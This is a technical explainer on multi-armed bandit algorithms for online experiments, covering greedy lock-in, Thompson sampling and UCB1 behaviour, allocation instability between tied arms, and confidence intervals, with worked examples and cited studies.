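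First, a new bandit starts with no data, so comparing it with an old one can be unfair. In an invented example from Ma, the old method picks photos with true click rates of 0.2%, 1.5% and 1.0%, and the new one picks photos with 0.3%, 2.0% and 1.0%. The new method is better because its best photo has a higher click rate. But on the first day of the test, the old bandit gives 356 of its 457 views to its best photo, while the new bandit splits its views almost evenly. At those true rates, the old bandit gets an average click rate of 1.3% and the new one 1.1%. Yelp could make the comparison fair by deleting the old bandits' data, but that would hurt results across the site.

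Yelp therefore compares only established bandits. For each photo, it calculates an interval that has an 80% posterior probability of containing the true click rate, and it groups photos whose intervals overlap. A bandit is established if, for seven days, either the top group has contained a single photo or every interval in the top group has been less than 20% as wide as it was under the prior. In the second case, the remaining photos are about equally good. In Ma's experience, once a photo's interval lies entirely above the others, the trailing photos soon get little traffic. In one bandit, each of them got only 1% to 5% of the views.

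This test measures only whether a bandit has settled on a photo, so one that settled on an inferior photo after a bad start could also pass.

The second problem comes from comparing only established bandits. Bandits with more traffic settle sooner, and they tend to belong to advertisers with bigger budgets or in densely populated areas. All the old bandits have had time to settle, but only some of the new ones have, so the two groups no longer contain similar advertisers. In another of Ma's invented examples, the new method's best bandit hasn't settled yet. Leaving it out lowers the new method's average click rate from 1.1% to 0.9%, so the old method looks better at 1.0%.

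Yelp pairs similar advertisers before the test, gives the new method to one of each pair at random, and drops any pair in which either bandit fails to settle. Ma warns that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The test also measures the effect mainly on advertisers whose bandits settle quickly, so Yelp can't tell from it what to expect across the whole site.

Yelp uses the design only when it has to, because it takes a lot of work. It first runs an ordinary A/B test and ignores the early period. Missing data counts against the new method, so Yelp adopts it if it wins anyway. If it loses, the result is unclear.

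### Testing many treatments on several metrics

Amazon researchers use bandits to screen many ideas before a conventional test. Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSMOO*, explain that an ordinary A/B test can compare only four to six versions of a page or feature, while a bandit platform can handle up to 40. The bandit typically runs for two weeks and moves traffic towards the more promising versions. The best few then go into an A/B test against the existing version for about four weeks, so the final decision rests on data with fixed assignment probabilities.

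A new version usually has to do well on more than one metric, such as revenue and customer satisfaction. Kalagarla and colleagues, for example, require a posterior probability of at least 66% that it improves each one. Every day, TSMOO draws a million sets of possible effects from the posterior. In each set, it keeps the versions that meet the requirement on every metric and picks the one with the largest effect on the main metric. If none qualifies, it picks the one closest to meeting the requirements. The share of draws in which a version is picked is its chance of being the best.

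Ordinary Thompson sampling would give each version a share of traffic equal to its estimated chance of being the best. TSMOO instead gives half the traffic to the first pick and half to a runner-up, which it finds by drawing again until a different version wins. If three versions had chances of 90%, 5% and 5%, they would get about 50%, 25% and 25% of the traffic. No version can get more than half of the traffic that the versions compete for, so TSMOO keeps collecting data on the trailing ones.

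Kalagarla and colleagues tested TSMOO in simulations that replayed data from the first three days of a real experiment, with adjusted effects. Each simulation ran for 14 days with 12 versions and two metrics, and succeeded if at least one of the rule's three recommendations was a true winner. With three winners among the 12, TSMOO succeeded 93–94% of the time, compared with 84–90% for Thompson sampling on a single metric and 89–94% for a rule that eliminates weak versions as it goes.

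They then simulated novelty effects, in which people's early reactions differ from their later ones. For the first three days, the simulation made the winners look worse than they were and the others look better. TSMOO's success rate fell to 63–66%, the single-metric rule's to 53–58%, and the elimination rule's to 49–62%.

But three of the 12 versions picked at random would include at least one of the three winners 62% of the time. TSMOO was far better than chance when people's reactions were stable, but only slightly better when the first three days were misleading. With a single winner, three random picks would include it 25% of the time, and TSMOO succeeded 27–32% of the time with novelty effects. Part of the reason may be that TSMOO still gives the early days full weight when it makes its recommendations.

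## Can a rule get stuck on an inferior arm for good?

The greedy rule can get stuck on an inferior arm for good, but Thompson sampling and UCB1 can't as long as the arms' true averages stay fixed and each rule's assumptions about rewards hold. Even then, both can take a very long time to return to the better arm, so in practice they can still get stuck.

### How the greedy rule gets stuck

Suppose a homework site has two hints with true success rates of 60% and 40%. A greedy rule shows each hint to one student and then always picks the hint with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better hint fails on its first student and the worse one succeeds. The better hint then has an average of 0, while the worse one's average stays above 0 however often it fails later. The rule never shows the better hint again, and each later student's chance of solving the problem is 20 percentage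 points lower than with the better hint.

The rule can also get stuck when both hints fail at first, which has probability 0.24. It then picks at random until one hint succeeds, and that hint gets every student from then on. Each random pick has a 0.3 probability of being the better hint and succeeding, and a 0.2 probability of being the worse hint and succeeding, so the worse hint succeeds first 40% of the time. This adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096, bringing the probability of getting stuck on the worse hint to 0.256. Some runs in which both hints succeed at first also get stuck on it, so the greedy rule settles on the worse hint more than a quarter of the time. Over 10,000 students, the average loss is at least 500 correct answers.

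Giving each hint more trials at the start makes getting stuck on an inferior one rarer but never impossible. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that, with yes-or-no rewards, a greedy rule always ends up giving one arm to all later participants. If it kept trying two unequal arms forever, their averages would approach their true rates, so the better arm would eventually lead for good and the rule would stop trying the other.

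Zhou and colleagues also show that if each hint's results were written out in advance as an endless list, the greedy rule would end up with the hint whose running average has the higher minimum. The rule drops a hint when its average falls below the other's. Averages swing most in the first few trials, so one early failure can decide the outcome.

People can get stuck on an inferior option for good without any bandit software, if each person picks the option with the best reviews so far. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated 1,000 people choosing greedily between two options. The combined results favored the worse option less often when the people were split into groups that couldn't see each other's results, because each group had its own chance of a good start. Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms such as Google and Netflix do explore,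 so purely greedy choice describes those systems poorly.

### When one arm's results reveal another's

In the hint example, trying one hint gives no information about the other, but in some problems it does. For example, if the site's operators knew that the two hints' success rates added up to 100%, they could learn both rates by trying either hint, and a greedy rule would find the better one.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when known links between arms prevent permanent lock-in. Their greedy rule finds the model that best fits the data so far, from a finite list of possible models, and picks the best arm under that model. It can get stuck if the list contains a "decoy", a false model whose best arm is actually inferior but has the average reward the model predicts.

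For example, suppose the true success rates of hints A and B are 60% and 40%, and the only other possibility the rule considers is 30% and 40%. If early results favour the false model, the site shows B. About 40% of students then succeed, which is what both models predict, so the results never correct the mistake. If the false model were 30% and 50% instead, the results for B would contradict it, and the rule would switch to A.

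Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of participants, though they point out that any reasonable rule succeeds in this case. With a decoy and one initial trial per arm, the greedy rule has a positive probability of picking the decoy arm forever. Their general lower bound on this probability can be extremely small, so the theorem shows that failure is possible without showing that it is common.

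Decoys exist in nearly all cases of several standard models, including the linear model, in which each feature of an arm adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose an email can include a picture and a discount. Including the picture adds 0.5 to a satisfaction score and leaving it out subtracts 0.5. For the discount, the amount is 0.25. The best email has both and scores 0.75, while an email with only the picture scores 0.25. A decoy model with effects of +0.125 for the picture and −0.125 for the discount also predicts 0.25 for the picture-only email, but ranks it best. A greedy rule that starts with this model may never try the discount again.

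Differences between participants can keep a rule from getting stuck. If rewards depend linearly on details of the person and the arm, and those details vary enough, the rule will eventually learn every effect in the model, whichever arms it picks. Slivkins and colleagues show that even tiny variation is enough to avoid permanent lock-in. This fits Chapelle and Li's explanation of why the greedy rule did well in their advertising test, where users and pages kept changing. However, the result depends on the linear model. If the rule can rely only on similar people responding similarly to similar arms, data on one arm is little help in predicting rewards from a very different one, and decoys again exist in nearly all cases.

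### When there are many arms

A greedy rule also does well when it has so many arms that several are nearly as good as the best. It still settles on one arm, but that arm is probably a good one.

Suppose a site has 100 videos whose true like rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so about ten have a rate of at least 90%. By a standard result on random walks, a video with a rate of exactly 90% has a 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 50% chance that its average stays above 80% from the first view onwards. With ten videos at or above 90%, the chance that none of their averages stays above 80% is at most 0.5¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. If even one does, the greedy rule can't settle permanently on a video with a true rate below 80%, because that video's average would eventually fall below the other's.

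Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study this effect when the number of arms is at least the square root of the horizon, or at least 100 arms for 10,000 participants. They assume that a reasonable share of the arms have true averages near the top. With yes-or-no rewards and a number of arms close to the square root of the horizon, they prove that the greedy rule's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. With more arms, it helps to pick a random subset and ignore the rest, because trying every arm even once uses too many participants.

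In one set of simulations, a greedy rule on a random subset of arms had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when those rules also used subsets. The other rules assigned too many participants to arms that were clearly not the best. This result gives little guidance for choosing between two hints or among a handful of thumbnails for a popular video, where there may be only one good arm.

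### When the horizon is short

Exploration gives some users an arm that looks worse, and a short horizon leaves less time to benefit from what is learned. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that a small chance of getting stuck on an inferior arm for good can be worth accepting. They keep the greedy rule but add imaginary trials to each arm's record, so that one early failure matters less.

In the hint example, suppose each hint starts with ten imaginary trials, seven of them successes. If the better hint then fails with its first student and the worse one succeeds with its first, their scores are 7/11 (0.64) and 8/11 (0.73). The rule picks the worse hint next, but if 40% of the students who then get it succeed, its score drops below 0.64 after five more students and the rule returns to the better one. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of settling on the worse hint for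 good below 1%, compared with over 25% without the imaginary trials.

They set the number of imaginary trials from the horizon and the estimated success rates, and compared the resulting rule with 13 others. The table gives the average regret for some of these rules in a simulation with five arms, each with a true success rate drawn at random between 1% and 99%.

| Rule | Regret after 3,000 participants | Regret after 8,000 participants |
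|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 132 | 347 |
| Greedy, with a random arm 10% of the time | 113 | 275 |
| Greedy, with a random arm for participant t with probability 1/t | 91 | 220 |
| UCB1 | 114 | 168 |
| KL-UCB | 47 | 63 |
| Thompson sampling | 24 | 30 |
| Greedy with imaginary trials | 17 | 23 |

The plain greedy rule's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of participants, as expected if the rule can lock in to an inferior arm permanently. It was still only slightly worse than UCB1 at 3,000 participants, because UCB1 explores so much. Thompson sampling was far better than both. Across all 24 set-ups, the greedy rule with imaginary trials had 13.5% less regret on average than its best competitor. All of these were simulations with stable success rates, immediate feedback and at most 8,000 participants. With a fixed number of imaginary trials, there would still be a small chance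 of permanent lock-in, so regret would eventually grow in proportion to the horizon. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adding more imaginary trials for longer horizons. When they base the number on the true success rates, their approximate upper limit on regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

### Choosing at random is not enough

A rule can choose at random and still get stuck for good. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, analyse a rule from mathematical psychology that keeps a probability of choosing each of two arms. When the chosen arm succeeds, its probability moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and when it fails, both probabilities stay the same.

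If the fraction is one half, each success for the worse arm halves the better arm's probability of being chosen, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to a finite number, so the better arm might never be chosen again. If the arms start at even odds and the worse one succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of this kind of failure is at least 3%, according to the formula in the paper.

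Lamberton and colleagues show that the better arm always wins in the end if the step size is 1/(n+1) after n participants. With these steps, the better arm's probability of being chosen falls no faster than a constant times 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all participants is infinite. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, leave a chance of permanent lock-in on the inferior arm. A cautious rule therefore needs to keep a trailing arm's probability from falling so fast that its sum over participants is finite.

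### Why Thompson sampling and UCB1 always come back

Thompson sampling meets this condition. While an arm goes unchosen, its posterior doesn't change, so its chance of a high draw doesn't fall. In the hint example, after one failure for the better hint and one success for the worse one, the posteriors are Beta(1,2) and Beta(2,1), and the better hint has a 1/6 chance of getting the next student. The worse hint's posterior narrows around 0.4 as the site collects more data on it. If the better hint still had only one failure, its chance would approach (1 − 0.4)², or 36%. Thompson sampling would probably return to it within a few students.

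The same argument works for larger counts. Any Beta posterior puts some probability above the leader's true rate if that rate is below 100%. An abandoned arm would therefore keep a fixed positive chance of being chosen for each participant, so with unlimited participants it would be certain to be chosen again.

UCB1 returns to an ignored arm because that arm's exploration bonus, √(2 ln(t)/n), grows without limit as t rises, while the bonus of an arm that keeps getting participants shrinks towards zero. The ignored arm therefore eventually has the higher score. In the hint example, UCB1 returns to the better hint by the seventh student at the latest, even if the worse hint has succeeded every time. After six students, the worse hint would have five successes in five trials and a score of 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, while the better hint would have one failure in one trial and a score of 0 + 1.89 = 1.89.

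### How many participants an inferior arm must get

A rule that always comes back must keep giving some participants to inferior arms. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 how many. Their theorem covers rules that do well on every problem of a given type, in the sense that regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the horizon. In the long run, such a rule must give an inferior arm an average of at least

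ln(T) / K(μ, μ*)

participants, where μ is the arm's true average, μ* is the best arm's, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the KL-UCB formula.

The bound arises because the trailing arm might be slightly better than the leader. If it were, it would still produce n results as poor as those seen with probability roughly e^(−nK). A rule that stopped trying the arm after such results would then lose an amount proportional to T. To keep the average loss small, the rule has to keep trying the arm until e^(−nK) is at most about 1/T, which happens when n is about ln(T)/K.

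For hints with success rates of 60% and 40%, K is 0.081. With 10,000 students, ln(T) is 9.21, so the worse hint must get about 114 students, which means about 23 fewer correct answers than if every student got the better hint. For the website's two messages, with click rates of 10% and 8%, K is only 0.0024, and by the formula the worse message gets about 3,900 of the first 10,000 visitors. With a million visitors, it gets about 5,800. The theorem describes the long run, so these figures are approximate, especially the one for 10,000 visitors.

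When rewards follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, K is gap²/2 and the bound becomes 2 ln(T)/gap². For a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 participants, that is 2 × 9.21 / 0.09, or about 205. A UCB rule with the bonus √(2 ln(t)/n) gives an inferior arm about this many participants, because it stops favouring the arm once the bonus shrinks to the size of the gap. Thompson sampling also matches the bound in the long run.

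The greedy rule can give an arm fewer participants than this only because it accepts losses proportional to the horizon in some runs.

Late trials of the inferior arm are rare because their total grows only logarithmically. With a gap of 0.3, the inferior arm gets about 205 of the first 10,000 participants but only about 102 of the next 990,000. This is good if the arm is inferior, but if its record is misleading, the rule will be slow to correct it.

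### How long the return can take

Suppose the site knows the leader's average exactly, and the trailing arm's observed average after n trials is 0.3 lower. UCB1 next tries the trailing arm when its bonus exceeds 0.3. Solving √(2 ln(t)/n) = 0.3 for t gives

t = e^(n × 0.09/2).

Suppose Thompson sampling starts with a flat prior and rewards are normal with a variance of 1. After n trials, the trailing arm's posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If its mean is 0.3 below the leader, a draw beats the leader only if it lands at least 0.3√n standard deviations above that mean. After 100 trials that is 3 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.

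| Trials of the trailing arm | UCB1 next tries it at about participant | Thompson sampling's chance of trying it, per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 (already due) | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 8,100 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 300 | 730,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Each extra 100 trials of an arm multiplies the time before UCB1 returns to it by e^4.5, or about 90. With 10,000 participants, UCB1 would return to an arm with 200 trials but not to one with 300. Under Thompson sampling, the arm with 200 trials would have only about a 10% chance of getting any of the next 10,000 participants.

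A single new trial doesn't settle much either. With 200 trials on record, a reward 1 point above the leader's average would bring UCB1's next trial forward from participant 8,100 to about 5,800, so the rule would try the arm again at once. A reward 1 point below the leader's average would delay the next trial until about participant 10,500.

These waits would be reasonable if bad luck were the only cause of misleading records. An arm that is truly as good as the leader has only a 1 in 90,000 chance of averaging at least 0.3 less over 200 trials, which is also the chance that Thompson sampling tries it. The rules become slow to return to an arm only when the evidence against it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The waits do harm when the record is misleading for another reason, such as early participants differing from later ones, because the rule then treats a common error as a very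 rare one.

The rule in the simulation table that picks a random arm with probability 1/t is also slow to return to a better arm. Its exploration probabilities add up to infinity, so it can't get stuck for good. But after the first five participants, it makes only about seven random choices in the next 8,000. Its average regret was 220, compared with 347 for the plain greedy rule and 30 for Thompson sampling.

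### A search for collapse in practice

Few studies check directly whether UCB1 settles on an early winner. One that does is *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues, 2026), from drug discovery, where researchers search huge libraries of molecules for those that might bind to a target protein. The researchers divided libraries of about 4 or 5 million molecules into 5 to 100 groups of similar molecules and treated each group as an arm. In each round, a bandit rule chose a group, a neural network picked 5,000 promising molecules from it, and a simulation scored how well they fitted the protein. The average score was the reward.

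Haddadnia and colleagues recorded how often UCB1 chose each group. It kept spreading its choices over several groups, and they found no strong evidence that one early winner took over. UCB1 also found nearly as many of the top 100 molecules as a method that scored the whole library every round. A greedy rule with some random exploration did much worse as the number of groups grew, which they attribute to its settling too early on weaker groups or making too little use of good ones.

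This is weak evidence about systems with thousands of participants, because each run had only 20 rounds of selection. With 100 groups, the rule could not choose every group once, so the runs were too short to show a long lock-in. Also, unlike a headline or a hint, a group's best molecules run out as the rule selects them, which lowers the group's later rewards and pushes the rule towards other groups.

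## Why does Thompson sampling pick a favourite among equally good arms?

When two arms are equally good, one is ahead by luck at any given moment, and Thompson sampling favours it. The lead shrinks as data accumulate, but the posteriors narrow equally fast, so the leader's advantage in the next assignment doesn't fade. UCB1's exploration bonus outweighs leads of this size, so UCB1 keeps assigning people to the arm with fewer participants.

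This explains Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations of two identical arms in the first section, where UCB1's split was usually close to even and Thompson sampling's could be almost anything. Their earlier paper, *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits*, reported the same contrast for arms that succeed half the time. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) repeated the Thompson sampling experiment with 5,000 participants per run, and one arm's count again covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. If every split is equally likely, one of the two arms gets more than 90% of the participants in one run out of five.

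### Two cases with exact answers

Suppose a homework site tests two hints that are so good that every student who sees either one solves the problem. After n₁ students have seen hint 1 and n₂ have seen hint 2, the posteriors are Beta(n₁+1, 1) and Beta(n₂+1, 1). Beta(n₁+1, 1) is the distribution of the largest of n₁+1 independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Hint 1 therefore gets the higher draw exactly when the largest of all n₁+n₂+2 numbers is one of its own. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the next student gets hint 1 with probability

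(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

Suppose nine students have seen hint 1, one has seen hint 2, and neither hint has failed. Thompson sampling shows hint 1 to the next student with probability 10/12, or 83%. Hint 2 falls behind only because the flat prior still strongly affects the estimate for an arm with one result. Its posterior mean is 2/3, compared with 10/11 for hint 1.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a particular order of hints. If k of n students get hint 1, the numerators multiply to k! × (n−k)! and the denominators to (n+1)!, whatever the order. There are n! / (k! × (n−k)!) such orders, so the probability that hint 1 gets exactly k students is 1/(n+1), and every count from 0 to n is equally likely. With 10,000 students, a split of 10,000 to 0 is as likely as a split of 5,000 to 5,000. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws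 a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

Now suppose that both hints are useless and every student fails. The posteriors are Beta(1, n₁+1) and Beta(1, n₂+1), which are the distributions of the smallest of n₁+1 and n₂+1 uniform numbers. Hint 1 gets the higher draw when the smallest number of all belongs to hint 2, so its probability of getting the next student is

(n₂ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

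After nine students with hint 1 and one with hint 2, the chance that the next student gets hint 1 is 2/12, or 17%. Each failure lowers a hint's estimate and makes the next students more likely to get the other one, so the split ends up very close to even. After n students, the standard deviation of hint 1's count is √((n+2)/12). For 10,000 students that is about 29, compared with 50 if a coin toss assigned each student.

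Kalvit and Zeevi proved both results, but their method works only when rewards never vary. For success rates in between, they rely on simulations. In these, as the success rate rises from zero, the distribution of the split quickly flattens from a spike at one half towards a uniform distribution. A site whose messages rarely get clicks starts out close to the second case, because nearly all of its early results are failures.

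### How luck keeps steering the split

With ordinary success rates, luck in the results also affects the split. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show how, using two arms with the same true average and normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. If arm 1's observed average is ahead by d, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 next with probability

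Φ(d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The square root is the standard error of d, which is the typical size of a lead that arises by luck.

Suppose each arm has had 50 participants and the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.2. If arm 1 leads by 0.2, it gets the next participant with probability Φ(1), or 84%. With 5,000 participants per arm, the standard error falls to 0.02, and a lead of 0.02 again gives arm 1 an 84% chance. Leads of about one standard error are common at any point in the experiment, so neither the assignment probability nor the split of participants settles at one half.

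A lead also tends to last until the total number of participants has grown several-fold, because an average over 5,000 results barely moves with the next 100. Meanwhile, the trailing arm gets fewer participants, so its unlucky average takes longer to correct.

This formula probably explains a result that *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* left unexplained. Kalvit and Zeevi tested three kinds of reward with a version of Thompson sampling that assumes normal rewards, and the split had a different distribution for each. Yes-or-no rewards with a 50% success rate have a variance of 0.25, so a rule that assumes a variance of 1 overestimates the standard error by a factor of two. A lead of one true standard error then gives the leader a 69% chance of being picked instead of 84%, so the splits should be less extreme.

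### Why UCB1 returns to an even split

If two arms always gave the same fixed reward, UCB1 would assign at most two participants in a row to either arm. Luck in the rewards lengthens these stretches, but the exploration bonus limits them. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) compares the bonus with the noise. For rewards with a variance of 1, the largest errors in an average of n results over a long run are about √(2 ln(ln T) / n), while a UCB bonus is √(2 ln(T) / n). With a horizon of T = 10,000, the bonus is about twice as large as the largest errors, and the ratio grows very slowly as T increases.

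If both hints have a 50% success rate and 10,000 students have taken part, a lead of one standard error is about 1 percentage point. UCB1 assigns each student to the hint with the higher score, which keeps the scores close to equal. With a 1-point lead, the scores are equal when the leader has had about 58% of the students. After a million students, a lead of one standard error would still give the leader 57%.

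Kalvit and Zeevi proved that UCB1's split between equal arms does approach one half. They think that its slowness misled earlier researchers into believing that it never did. Their theorem also covers unequal arms. If the horizon T is large, the better of two arms gets a share λ that solves

1/√(1−λ) − 1/√λ = gap × √(T / (2 ln T)).

A gap of zero gives λ = 1/2, an even split. For the website with click rates of 10% and 8%, the right-hand side is 0.47 after 10,000 visitors, so message A gets only about 65% of them. After a million visitors, its share would be 96%. UCB1 splits visitors evenly between equal arms because it explores so much, and for the same reason it is slow to favour a better arm.

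### Which arms get a predictable number of participants

Statisticians call a rule stable if luck has almost no effect on how many participants each arm gets. In the formal definition, from a 1982 paper by Lai and Wei, each arm has a target count that depends on the horizon and the true reward distributions but not on chance. As the horizon grows, the target grows without limit, and the arm's actual count divided by its target approaches 1. Stability matters for later analysis of the data because it guarantees that the usual confidence intervals are valid in the long run.

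In *Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference* (2026), Qiyang Han proves that the number of times Thompson sampling with normal draws pulls an arm is predictable if and only if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm.

Over a long enough horizon T, the number of times an inferior arm is pulled is close to Lai and Robbins's minimum in nearly every run, not only on average. For rewards with a variance of 1, that minimum is 2 ln(T)/gap². In 10,000 simulated runs with a gap of 1 and a horizon of 10,000, Halder and colleagues found that the inferior arm's count clustered around its predicted value and the better arm's share of pulls was close to 100%. When the two arms were equally good, the shares spread almost uniformly from 0 to 100%.

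When several arms tie for best, Thompson sampling splits nearly all participants among them in random proportions. Han models these proportions with two equations. In the first, each arm's share drifts towards its current assignment probability. In the second, the accumulated luck in its results fades as new luck arrives. Time in these equations is the logarithm of the number of participants, so the split changes about as much between participants 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. The long-run distribution of the split depends only on how many arms are tied, not on their success rates or the amount of noise.

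Han's explanation is that the number of times an arm is chosen is predictable when the influence of noise on its assignments dies out. For an inferior arm or a single best arm, the gap in average reward eventually outweighs the noise. Tied arms have no gap, so noise always matters. The explanation doesn't yet extend to the Beta version of Thompson sampling for yes-or-no rewards, and Han leaves open what would play the role of noise there.

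### Confidence intervals when arms are tied

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an arm's average and relies on the error in that average being normally distributed. Under Thompson sampling, the error isn't normally distributed when arms are tied. An arm whose average is low by chance gets fewer participants, so its estimate stays too low, while an arm whose average is high by chance gets more participants, which corrects its estimate.

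Han simulated the actual distribution of these errors, in units of the standard error. With two tied arms, the error falls below −2.57 in 2.5% of cases and above 1.90 in another 2.5%. A correct 95% interval therefore has to run from 1.90 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it. (The formula printed in the paper has these two distances the wrong way round. By the paper's own simulated values, that version would contain the true average only about 91% of the time, hardly better than the ordinary interval at about 90%.)

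Han simulated the method with four arms, two of them tied for best, and with five arms, three of them tied, using 20,000 participants in each simulation. The new intervals contained the true averages about as often as they should, but for the tied arms, ordinary intervals contained them much less often. Han repeated each simulation only 100 times, which is too few to reliably tell whether intervals contain the true average 91% or 95% of the time.

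The method also requires knowing how many arms are tied, which the owner of a real site doesn't know, but in practice the exact number hardly matters. From two tied arms to six, the lower value is between −2.57 and −2.51 and the upper one between 1.78 and 1.90. An interval from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it is therefore wide enough whether or not the arm is tied. But Han's theory assumes that arms are either exactly equal or clearly different, and gives no guarantee for gaps so small that the experiment can barely detect them.

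### Low regret or predictable counts

UCB1 gives equal arms similar numbers of participants and Thompson sampling usually has lower regret, so it is natural to look for a rule that does both well. Chen and Lu prove that there is a limit. They define allocation variability as the standard deviation of an arm's count across repetitions of the experiment, for whichever arm has the largest. For any rule whose average loss per participant shrinks to zero, they show that

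worst-case regret × worst-case allocation variability ≥ constant × T^(3/2)

when the horizon T is long enough. The worst case means the largest value over all problems of a given type.

Their argument uses two arms with normal rewards and works like this:

1. Let g be the average number of participants that the inferior arm gets. It depends on the gap. When the gap is zero, the arms are interchangeable and g is T/2.
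2. To keep regret low, g has to fall quickly as the gap grows.
3. With only g results from the inferior arm, no rule can reliably tell the true gap from one that is larger by 1/√g. In a fair share of runs, the rule will act as if the gap were the larger one. The count must therefore vary between runs by about as much as g differs between the two gaps.
4. Suppose g falls from T/2 to about T/4 over m steps of this size. Each step is roughly 1/√T wide, so the gap is then about m/√T, and regret is around (m/√T) × (T/4), which is proportional to m√T.
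5. At least one of the m steps must lower g by T/(4m) or more, so the count varies by about that much. Multiplying this by the regret cancels m and leaves T^(3/2).

A rule that cuts off the inferior arm at the first sign of a gap has lower regret than one that reacts gradually, but the number of times it picks each arm is less predictable.

The lowest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve grows like √T. The theorem implies that the arm counts of any rule that achieves this rate must vary by an amount proportional to T, the largest possible scale. Such a rule therefore cannot be stable, which answers a question Praharaj and Khamaru posed in 2025. At the other extreme, a site that alternates between its arms has no variability but learns nothing. Once a rule learns at all, its worst-case variability grows faster than √T.

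UCB1 is close to the first extreme. Its worst-case regret is above the minimum by a factor of only √(ln T), so its counts must vary by at least about T/√(ln T). UCB1 is classed as stable only because √(ln T) grows without bound, and that factor is still only about 3.7 at a million participants. The constant in Chen and Lu's proof is also small, about 0.001, so the theorem shows how regret and variation in the counts scale but gives no useful minimum for a particular experiment.

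### A rule with an adjustable bonus

Chen and Lu also show that a simple rule comes close to this limit. Their UCB-f gives each arm the score

observed average + f(t) / √n,

where n is the arm's number of trials and f is a function that the designer chooses. UCB1 uses f(t) = √(2 ln t). If f grows at least as fast as ln t and no faster than √t, worst-case regret is at most of order √T × f(T), and worst-case variability is at most of order T × ln(T) / f(T). A larger f gives steadier counts and more regret.

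They approximate UCB-f's counts by finding the split at which all arms have equal scores. The table gives the resulting figures for a million students. The second column is the split between two hints that each have a 50% success rate, when one happens to lead by a standard error. The other columns are for hints with success rates of 60% and 40%.

| f(t) | Split between equal hints | Students given the 40% hint | Correct answers lost |
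|---|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln t), as in UCB1 | 57 to 43 | 660 | 130 |
| ln t | 53 to 47 | 4,200 | 830 |
| t^(1/4) × ln t | 50.1 to 49.9 | 348,000 | 69,500 |

The third choice of f makes both worst-case regret and worst-case variability grow like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In this example it almost removes the tilt between equal hints, but it shows more than a third of the first million students a hint that is plainly worse. The function ln t is a more sensible compromise here.

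Chen and Lu suggest that a platform should choose f according to how much its creators or sellers dislike uncertainty. They add regret to the allocation variability raised to a power ρ, where a higher ρ means that creators dislike uncertainty more. When ρ is below 1/2, the platform should just minimise regret. Between 1/2 and 2, it should use UCB-f with an f that depends on ρ. The third row of the table shows their choice for ρ = 1. Above 2, the platform should stop learning and rotate through the arms.

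### Steadier versions of Thompson sampling

Halder and colleagues change Thompson sampling itself by widening the distribution from which it draws. Their Stable Thompson Sampling multiplies each posterior's variance by a factor γ, which grows slowly with the horizon. In the formula for two equal arms, this divides the lead by √γ before it affects the assignment:

Φ(d / (√γ × standard error)).

One simulation set γ to 4 × (ln T)^0.4, which is 9.7 for a horizon of 10,000. A lead of one standard error then gives the leader a 63% chance of getting the next participant instead of 84%. From the formula, the standard deviation of an arm's share is roughly 33/√γ percentage points, or about 10 points here, compared with 29 if all splits were equally likely. The preference for one arm becomes much weaker, but about one run in 20 would still end with a split more uneven than 70 to 30.

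Halder and colleagues prove that their rule is stable when at most two arms tie for best. They simulated four arms with true averages of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 over 10,000 runs. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true averages about as often as they should, at every level from 75% to 99%.

Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any number of tied arms. They also show that γ can grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as it grows without limit. Their second fix keeps the posterior's width unchanged and adds a bonus of √(2β ln(T) / n) to each draw, where β also grows slowly. The arm with fewer participants gets the larger bonus, which pushes the split back towards even, much as UCB1 does.

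Both repairs increase regret because they also assign more participants to inferior arms. Under the widened rule, an inferior arm gets about 2γ ln(T/γ)/gap² participants. For a gap of 0.3 and γ = 9.7, that is about 1,500 of the first 10,000, compared with 205 under ordinary Thompson sampling. Regret rises from about 60 to 450. These figures are approximate because they come from long-run formulas.

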